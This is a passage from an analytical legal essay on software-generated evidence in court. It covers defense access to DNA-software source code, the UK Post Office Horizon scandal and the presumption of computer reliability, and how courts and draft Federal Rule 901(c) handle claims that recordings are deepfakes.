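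The example of STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, supports the ruling less than it first appears to. Early in the opinion, the judges wrote that analysts found coding errors in STRmix after a court forced its makers to reveal the code. Later they accepted that testing had caught the errors first. They also wrote that STRmix had produced false results in sixty cases, but in a footnote they quoted a news report that the old and new ratios "appear[ed] to be the same". Two computer scientists who filed a brief said that 24 of the sixty cases needed new ratios.

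STRmix (2021) published a response within two weeks, objecting that several briefs had misdescribed the program. In a later case, New Jersey accused one of the two scientists of mischaracterizing the record in both cases. FST is therefore a good reason to read a program's code, while STRmix is a better reason to test the program.

### People v. Wakefield

In April 2022, New York's highest court ruled for the prosecution in *People v Wakefield*, a case about the DNA program TrueAllele. *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) recounts that two years earlier, in *People v. Williams*, a slim majority had held that a trial judge should not have admitted the output of another program, FST, without a full hearing on general acceptance. John Wakefield had already had such a hearing, and Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) concluded that the trial judge had reasonably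 found TrueAllele's approach generally accepted.

The court also held that Wakefield had no right to the source code, either for the hearing or to confront the witnesses against him. According to New York Appellate Digest (2022), a concurring opinion suggested that a future defendant might get the code under a protective order.

The New York court mainly asked whether scientists accepted the method, while the New Jersey court mainly asked whether the defense could check that the software carried it out correctly. Scientists can accept the mathematics in a published paper without knowing whether a programmer mistyped a line of the code. The New Jersey approach seems better for a new program, because general acceptance of a method is weak evidence that the code is correct when nobody outside the company has examined it.

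### Reading the code or testing the program

Prosecutors argue that a court can learn more from tests on known samples than from source code. The guidelines that American DNA laboratories follow also call for testing instead of code review. An engineer could read all 170,000 lines of TrueAllele's code without learning how often it is wrong, and could easily miss a bad biological assumption.

But tests cover only the samples someone tries. If the variant frequencies in the test samples never add up to more than 0.97, the tests won't trigger FST's hidden step. An engineer who has seen that number in the code can prepare samples just above and below it. This is why Adams wanted to run the code as well as read it. He wouldn't have needed eight and a half years, since an expert can start with the main calculations and whatever changed after the last validation study.

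Source code is much less useful for learned models. Programmers wrote FST's 0.97 rule, so a reader could find it in the code, but a trained face-recognition program has no written rule for deciding that two faces match. The defense would learn more from a working copy of the version the police used and a description of the training photographs. The ordinary code around the model is still worth examining, because it may crop or brighten a photograph or set the score that counts as a match.

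### Secrecy and cost

Companies have reason to keep their code secret. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, and a rival could save years of work by copying his. But a defense expert isn't usually a rival, and courts use protective orders even in lawsuits between rivals. Pickett's proposed order excluded anyone who developed competing software or had a commercial interest in it. The code would have stayed on a computer that Cybergenetics supplied, lawyers would have filed everything under seal, and violators would have faced civil and criminal penalties. New Jersey's attorney general conceded that disclosure wouldn't harm the prosecution's case.

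The dispute was over the terms of the review, which can prevent an effective review even when no one refuses to allow one. An expert who can't run the code or copy a line of it into a report will struggle to prove that a fault exists, and few would risk a $1 million fine to try.

Money is a bigger obstacle than secrecy for most defendants. If an expert charges $300 an hour and needs 200 hours, the review costs $60,000, and the next defendant may have to pay for another. As with validation studies, one independent review of each program could serve many cases. Police laboratories could help by buying software only if the contract gives defense experts reasonable access, which companies that want the sale would have a strong reason to accept.

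### Face searches and Cybercheck

The New Jersey appeals court applied similar reasoning to face recognition in State v. Arteaga (2023). After a store robbery, New York police ran an image through a face-search program, which suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked his photograph from a lineup. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the program, including its error rates, along with any edits to the image, the other possible matches and the analyst's qualifications.

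The ruling matters because people made the identification, so a jury might never have heard that a program had picked Arteaga out first. Much of what the court ordered was also easy to provide, such as a list of other candidates, which takes minutes to copy.

The Canadian company that makes Cybercheck said the software used machine learning and publicly available online data to place a suspect's devices near a crime scene. In 2023 a judge in Akron, Ohio, barred prosecutors from using it in a murder case after the company's founder declined to disclose how it worked. Source code would have helped, but it might have helped more to have volunteers carry their phones along recorded routes and then ask the company where each of them had been.

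### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office scandal shows what can happen when a defendant can't get that evidence.

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, which used it to track money in local branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon data, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

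The Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £25,000. He represented himself and lost, and a costs order of £321,000 then bankrupted him. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after her lawyers had tried repeatedly to get more of Horizon's records. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over, was important evidence in that case. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk by statute in May 2024.

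It is less clear how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. Its effect may have been indirect, because a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that a system works has little reason to collect its error log. A defendant can shift the burden back by showing that the software may have been faulty, but may need the error log to show this.

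The previous rule was stricter on paper. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer document had to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. But section 69 could be easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's till system had been working, and a Fujitsu engineer could probably have given similar evidence about Horizon.

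### Where reform stands

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely records. Its exclusions included text messages, photographs and breathalyzer readings.

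Excluding breathalyzers is hard to justify on principle. New Jersey's highest court ordered a review of one model's source code in 2008, and the reviewers found errors that affected how courts had used its results. The ministry's practical concern is easier to understand. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's warning that making prosecutors prove every device worked could slow cases down. A duty to disclose known faults would be much less burdensome than a duty to prove reliability every time.

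In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby goes further and proposes reversing the presumption so that courts can exclude unreliable computer evidence more efficiently. Reversing it would still leave a problem with probabilistic software, since proof that a face-search program was working properly wouldn't show that it had found the right man. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on probabilistic systems in criminal justice, told the ministry that the presumption was out of date for such systems.

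Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, tried to restore section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment on February 11, 2026. She returned with a redrafted version on March 10. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said a meeting with the minister gave him the impression that she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also cited a letter from her saying that German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output.

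The bill became law in May 2026. In September the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", and the presumption appears to remain in place. Lord Beamish had told the Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the system that some branches used before Horizon. The woman whose conviction was at issue had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

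Changing the procedure rules may not be enough to end the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record that in June its members agreed their rules couldn't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the same limit would probably apply, although the members weren't discussing computer evidence.

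Procedure rules could still improve access. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer error "without having proper access to the system". A rule could require prosecutors to identify the software and version behind their evidence, ask the supplier for its log of known errors, and give that log to the defense before trial.

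## Deciding whether a recording is genuine

A log of known errors can help a defendant whose accusers rely on faulty software, but not someone who says a recording of their voice was forged, because the program that cloned the voice may have worked perfectly.

### Recognizing a voice or a room

One witness is usually enough to meet the sufficient-evidence standard that US federal courts apply to recordings. The witness can be someone who was in the room or someone who knows the speaker's voice.

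In Burnley v. Valentin (2026), a settlement dispute in a federal court in Virginia, the plaintiff offered a recording of a phone call and the defendant called it a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Daniel Capra, in an April memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), argues that such testimony is not enough when a deepfake is possible. If a clone is good enough, the witness would recognize the voice whether or not the defendant had spoken, so the testimony hardly helps the judge decide whether the recording is genuine.

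Courts disagree about how much recognizable details in a video prove. An Iowa woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothes and the distinctive tattoo on the man's hand. The police never recovered the device that recorded it. Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the man's conviction in State v. Amyda, according to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026). The woman's testimony was enough to authenticate the video, and the defense had cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

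In February 2026 New York's highest court took a much stricter view in Matter of M.S., a family court case about videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The judges held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. Much of the footage matched the real home, but the majority reasoned that people who make deepfakes usually start with real pictures of real places. The majority also pointed to the technical skills of someone in the videos' chain of custody. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that the party offering a video would now need an expert whenever an opponent claimed it was a deepfake, even without evidence.

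The New York majority is right that a matching sofa proves little. But almost any video could be a forgery, and a court that required every proponent to rule that out would exclude a lot of genuine evidence. This would hurt victims most, since they often can't say who filmed the video.

### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The federal rule-makers' working draft would first require the opponent to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of the item. Saying that deepfakes are easy to make would not be enough. If the opponent has no such evidence, the judge would apply the ordinary test.

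If the opponent does have it, the judge excludes the item unless the proponent persuades the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognizes the voice will not ordinarily be enough at this stage.

Unless the court orders otherwise, the opponent must also give reasonable notice before trial so that the proponent has time to respond. The draft does not specify how many days, because a party may discover signs of forgery late or first see the recording during the trial. The same steps apply to items that normally need no witness to authenticate them, such as newspapers.

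In the earlier example, a woman offers a threatening voicemail as evidence against her former business partner and calls her bookkeeper to identify his voice. The result depends on what evidence the partner has.

| What the partner offers | Present rule | Draft Rule 901(c) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| His lawyer's remark that anyone can clone a voice | Admitted | Admitted, with no inquiry |
| His sworn denial that he left the message | Admitted | Unclear whether this triggers the higher standard |
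| Phone records showing no call, and an analyst who found traces of cloning | Admitted, and the jury decides | Excluded, unless she persuades the judge that it is probably genuine |

Suppose the partner gives notice six weeks before trial that he will rely on the phone records and the analyst. The woman asks her own phone company for its records, which show that the message came from a landline at the partner's new office. His records covered only his mobile phone. She wouldn't have needed this evidence to get the voicemail admitted under the present rule, but under the draft it could decide whether the voicemail is admitted. The judge would still have to consider the analyst's findings, since somebody else could have played a cloned voice down that line. Early notice is valuable because phone companies keep their records for only a limited time.

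The sworn denial is a hard case because the partner's testimony is evidence that a reasonable person could believe. Still, it shows only that he wasn't the speaker. A human mimic could have made the recording, so a judge might also want some sign that AI was used. Accepting a denial alone would let anyone willing to lie under oath force the proponent to meet the higher standard, but requiring more may mean that an honest person whose voice was cloned has to pay an expert before the judge will look into it.

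The draft also covers only generative AI. If someone used ordinary editing software to cut the word "not" out of a real voicemail, the lower standard would still apply. The Committee chose the narrower term after Professor Rebecca Delfino warned that "artificial intelligence" could cover a security video that someone had merely sharpened. Capra adds that standard tools should catch older kinds of fakes more easily. But the person on the recording often can't tell whether a forger used generative AI, and is no better off if the forger didn't. The draft could cover any digital fabrication without much risk of baseless challenges, since the opponent would still need evidence.

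### Fifteen judges out of 931

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules concluded that an amendment on deepfakes wasn't warranted for now because few courts had dealt with them. It decided to keep refining the draft amendment so it could act without delay if that changed.

The Committee also relied on a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. In January 2026 the Center wrote to all district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and to the judges of two specialized courts, and 931 of them (45%) replied. Fifteen judges said a litigant had challenged an image, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten of them had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, and none had seen more than four. Most of the challenges arose in civil cases.

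The survey measured challenges, so it would miss a deepfake that fooled everyone but include a baseless attack on a genuine video. Only four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find the case, and one of those cases was about a zoomed-in clip. State judges, who hear most family disputes and requests for restraining orders, weren't in the sample. The survey is good evidence that few federal judges have had to rule on a deepfake claim, but it provides little evidence of how many fakes courts have accepted.

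Capra told the Committee that most respondents favored a rule on deepfakes. The judges who had faced a challenge, a very small group, opposed changing the rules by ten to five.

The replies also show that judges might apply the opponent's initial burden differently. Among 17 judges who answered a question about past challenges, eight had required some initial showing and nine hadn't. Of the judges with no experience of a challenge, 82% said they would require a showing, and 679 described what they would want. Of those 679, 283 would accept minimal evidence such as an affidavit, 240 wanted only a reasoned argument, which is less than the draft requires, and 22 would insist on an expert. The partner's sworn denial might therefore be enough for many judges.

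### Whether to act now

Capra's main argument for moving ahead is that rule-making is slow. If the Committee had approved the draft for public comment in spring 2026, the rule could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest. On the same timetable, approval in spring 2027 would push that date to December 2029. The Committee could have spent the comment period watching what happened in the courts and withdrawn the draft if deepfakes remained rare.

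He also expects judges to get better at spotting deepfakes than jurors, because judges will see more of them, and argues that judges need the higher standard to keep fakes from the jury. In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, Grossman and Grimm (2025) make a related argument for a new rule, on the grounds that a fake may prejudice a jury once it has been seen.

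Edward Cheng, the law professor who compared states that follow Frye with those that follow Daubert, thinks the present rules are adequate. If forgeries become common, he argues, jurors will stop trusting recordings on their own and rely instead on the witness who presents them. He notes that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, yet courts generally manage without special evidence rules for them. Riana Pfefferkorn argued in 2020 that courts already had sufficient tools, and still holds that view, according to Starling Lab (2026).

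Capra replies that deepfakes could fool jurors for years before their expectations adjusted. Even then, a general distrust of recordings would count against genuine ones as much as fakes. This seems right. The comparison with eyewitnesses isn't reassuring either, since mistaken eyewitnesses have helped convict many innocent people. But the draft would also keep out some genuine recordings.

The Committee took up the issue again in Boston on October 15, 2026. OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause problems for American courts, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). By early December, there was still no sign that the Committee had released draft Rule 901(c) for public comment. The Standing Committee, whose approval it would need, next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets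 October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

In 2025 a California judge caught plaintiffs in a housing dispute offering fabricated videos of a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman in one of them spoke in a monotone, had a fuzzy face and kept repeating the same expressions, and that her mouth didn't match her words. Kolakowski compared it with a genuine video of the same witness that the plaintiffs had also filed, and the accent, rhythm and gestures were completely different. The metadata also indicated that an iPhone 6 had recorded one video, although the plaintiffs' account depended on features that only much newer iPhones have.

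Kolakowski ended the case as a sanction, to stop the plaintiffs from continuing and to deter others. She didn't need a new evidence rule to do this, but the fake was easy to detect. Capra calls the video "one of the worst deepfakes ever", and few forgers will give the judge a genuine recording for comparison. Kolakowski also suspected other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Draft Rule 901(c) would have required the plaintiffs to prove those exhibits genuine, but only if the defendants could first produce evidence of fabrication.

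### An indictment based on a fabricated recording

In a federal case in Texas, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without stating the reason on the public record. The facts became public in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant in open court for obstruction of justice. The rule-makers learned of the case from a judge who mentioned it in the survey.

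Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that nobody has established that generative AI produced the recording, and that no public information suggests a forensic examination exposed it as fake. The case is therefore evidence that a fabricated recording can get someone charged, but the recording isn't a confirmed deepfake. Draft Rule 901(c) wouldn't have prevented the indictment, because the federal evidence rules don't apply to grand juries.

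A fake recording could also do harm in a restraining order case before anyone can challenge it. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could easily clone his voice to make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse. He thought the judge would sign the order "every single time". Judges often grant a temporary order after hearing only one side, so no opponent is present to offer evidence of forgery.

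### Louisiana's duty on lawyers

Louisiana's Act 250, passed in 2025, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who knew or should have known that evidence was false or artificially manipulated breaks the law by offering it without saying so.

The Louisiana duty applies before anyone objects, so it can catch a fake that the opponent would have missed. Under draft Rule 901(c), nothing happens until the opponent finds evidence. But the Louisiana duty doesn't help a judge decide a real dispute, because a lawyer can make every reasonable inquiry and still believe a client who is lying. It also doesn't bind people who represent themselves, including many who ask for restraining orders. A state could sensibly adopt both.

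A lawyer can ask to see the phone that made the recording, get the original file instead of a forwarded copy, and find out who else had access. Reasonable diligence can't require the lawyer to recognize a deepfake by watching it. In their guidance for judges, the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute include similar questions about origin, access and alterations, and advise looking for corroborating evidence. A lawyer should be cautious if a client recorded something last month and has already lost the phone, the backup and the original message.

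### How well people spot fakes

A recent experiment suggests that judges and lawyers shouldn't trust their own eyes and ears. The abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly but significantly worse than chance.

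Participants did no better than chance with images and audio, and they tended to accept synthetic items as real. They did worse than chance with video and text, tending to dismiss genuine items as fake. Legal training made no difference. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

The test had 28 items spread over four media, so the scores depend heavily on which items the researchers chose. If a few of the genuine videos looked odd, people would do worse than they would with a typical selection. The choice of items matters less for the finding about legal training because lawyers and nonlawyers faced the same task. In court, a judge also learns where a recording came from and may have another recording to compare it with, as Kolakowski did. The bookkeeper may judge the partner's voice better than a stranger would,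 but her certainty doesn't prove that she is right.

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a lower initial burden for the opponent than the Committee does. The opponent would only have to identify a specific, articulable basis for believing that AI had generated or materially altered the item. The proponent would then have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the item is authentic. Judges would routinely consider technical screening, the file's history and expert help. The partner could probably meet the initial burden with his phone records alone. The lower burden is fairer to someone who can't pay an analyst, although it would require more hearings about genuine recordings.

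### What detection software can add

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether chatbots could recognize videos from OpenAI's Sora. It took 20 videos that promoted false claims and used a free tool to remove Sora's visible watermark. Grok failed to identify the unmarked videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With the watermark left on, Grok still failed 30% of the time and ChatGPT 7.5%, while Gemini identified every video. These are general chatbots, so the results are weak evidence of how specialized forensic software would perform, but they do show that a litigant learns almost nothing when a chatbot says a video is real.

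Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner, wrote in Forbes in February 2026 that specialized detectors can do well on laboratory collections, but that their accuracy drops sharply on compressed and reposted files and on files made with techniques missing from the detectors' training data. Maura Grossman told Thomson Reuters that automated tools often fail and that even human experts can give only probabilities.

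A detector's false alarm rate can change whether a court accepts a recording as genuine. Suppose a detector flags 90% of cloned voicemails and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. A judge who thought there was a 10% chance that the woman's voicemail was fake would raise it to 50% after a flag. If the poor sound quality of phone calls pushed the false alarm rate up to 30%, the same flag would raise the chance to only 25%. Under the higher standard in draft Rule 901(c), the woman would have to show that the voicemail was more likely than not genuine. She would fail in the first situation, where the chance that it was genuine is 50%, and succeed in the second, where it is 75%. The detector's maker may never have measured the false alarm rate on voicemails.

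A result of "no sign of AI" needs the same care. If the detector catches only 20% of a new cloning program's output, that result would lower the judge's estimate of the chance that the recording is fake from 10% to about 9%. An analyst who reports a score such as "86% likely fake" should therefore be able to say how the detector performs on this kind of recording and whether compression or poor lighting could have produced the same score.

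### Provenance records and chain of custody

A court can look for proof of where a file came from instead of looking for signs of forgery. Technology companies have developed the C2PA standard for this purpose. A camera or phone that supports it attaches a cryptographically signed record when it makes a file. The record can show which device made the file, when, and what edits followed. Several large camera makers have joined this or related efforts. But Daniel notes that the vast majority of photographs offered as evidence carry no such record, so a missing record is not a sign of forgery.

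A valid record of how a file was made doesn't prove that the events in it were real. Someone can display a fake image on a screen and photograph it, and the camera will correctly record that it took a picture. If someone plays a cloned voice into a phone, the voicemail will be a genuine recording of synthetic speech, with accurate records of the time and the number that called.

Daniel recommends examining the device that made the recording, and considers this the only consistently reliable method when authenticity is seriously disputed. A real photograph sits among thousands of others, with consistent file numbers, timestamps and location records. If a threatening message exists only as a screenshot, with no trace in the phone's message database, notifications or backups, someone probably made it up. Daniel earns a living from such examinations, but the reasoning is sound, because a forger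 would have to falsify many records without introducing a contradiction. However, an examination costs money, exposes the rest of the phone's contents unless the judge restricts the search, and is impossible if nobody can find the device, as in Amyda.

The chain of custody, a record of who has held an item and when, can show only that nobody altered a recording after the police received it. In the Texas case, perfect custody records from the government would have made no difference, because the recording was false when the informant handed it over. For a disputed voicemail, the most useful evidence may come from outside the file, such as the phone company's records or proof that the supposed speaker was on a plane.

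### The liar's dividend

As more people learn about deepfakes, a person caught on a genuine recording can more easily claim that it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

Even an unsupported claim can take a lot of work to answer. In DeMissie v. Ford (2026), a man suing after a struggle with casino security in Nevada said that someone had inserted deepfaked speech into the footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police supplied a sworn statement from the administrator of their video system, the casino company supplied a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

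The opponent's initial burden in draft Rule 901(c) would let a judge reject unsupported claims of fakery earlier, but it concerns whether the jury may hear the recording, so it wouldn't directly stop a lawyer from telling jurors that they can't believe anything they see. Judges can limit that argument by excluding evidence that is more likely to confuse the jury than to help it. In United States v. Peterson, the trial judge barred the defense from demonstrating how easily someone can fake a text message, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019 because the demonstration had no connection to the messages in the case. Judges can also control what lawyers say. In Lee v. City of Troy (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defense after its lawyer told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

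Not every judge uses these powers. In United States v. Martinez (2026), a California federal judge refused to let a defendant inspect the government's wiretap equipment for signs of fabrication, but still let the defendant argue fabrication to the jury. The Iowa defendant in Amyda also told jurors, without evidence, that the video was fake.

A judge must let criminal defendants argue that the prosecution hasn't proved its case. The defense in Amyda could fairly have told the jury that the police never found the device or traced the video's history, since both are facts about that video. A lawyer who argues only that AI can fake anything gives the jury no facts about the recording itself.

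Canadian judges have similar guidance. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains that the Council tells judges neither to accept a claim of fakery just because deepfake technology exists nor to dismiss it without considering it, but to decide from the rest of the evidence. In R v Medow (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect more deepfakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

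Controlling what lawyers say can't remove doubts that jurors bring to court. Participants in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study were already too quick to dismiss genuine video. A party with a genuine video may therefore need to show the jury where it came from, even if nobody has challenged it.
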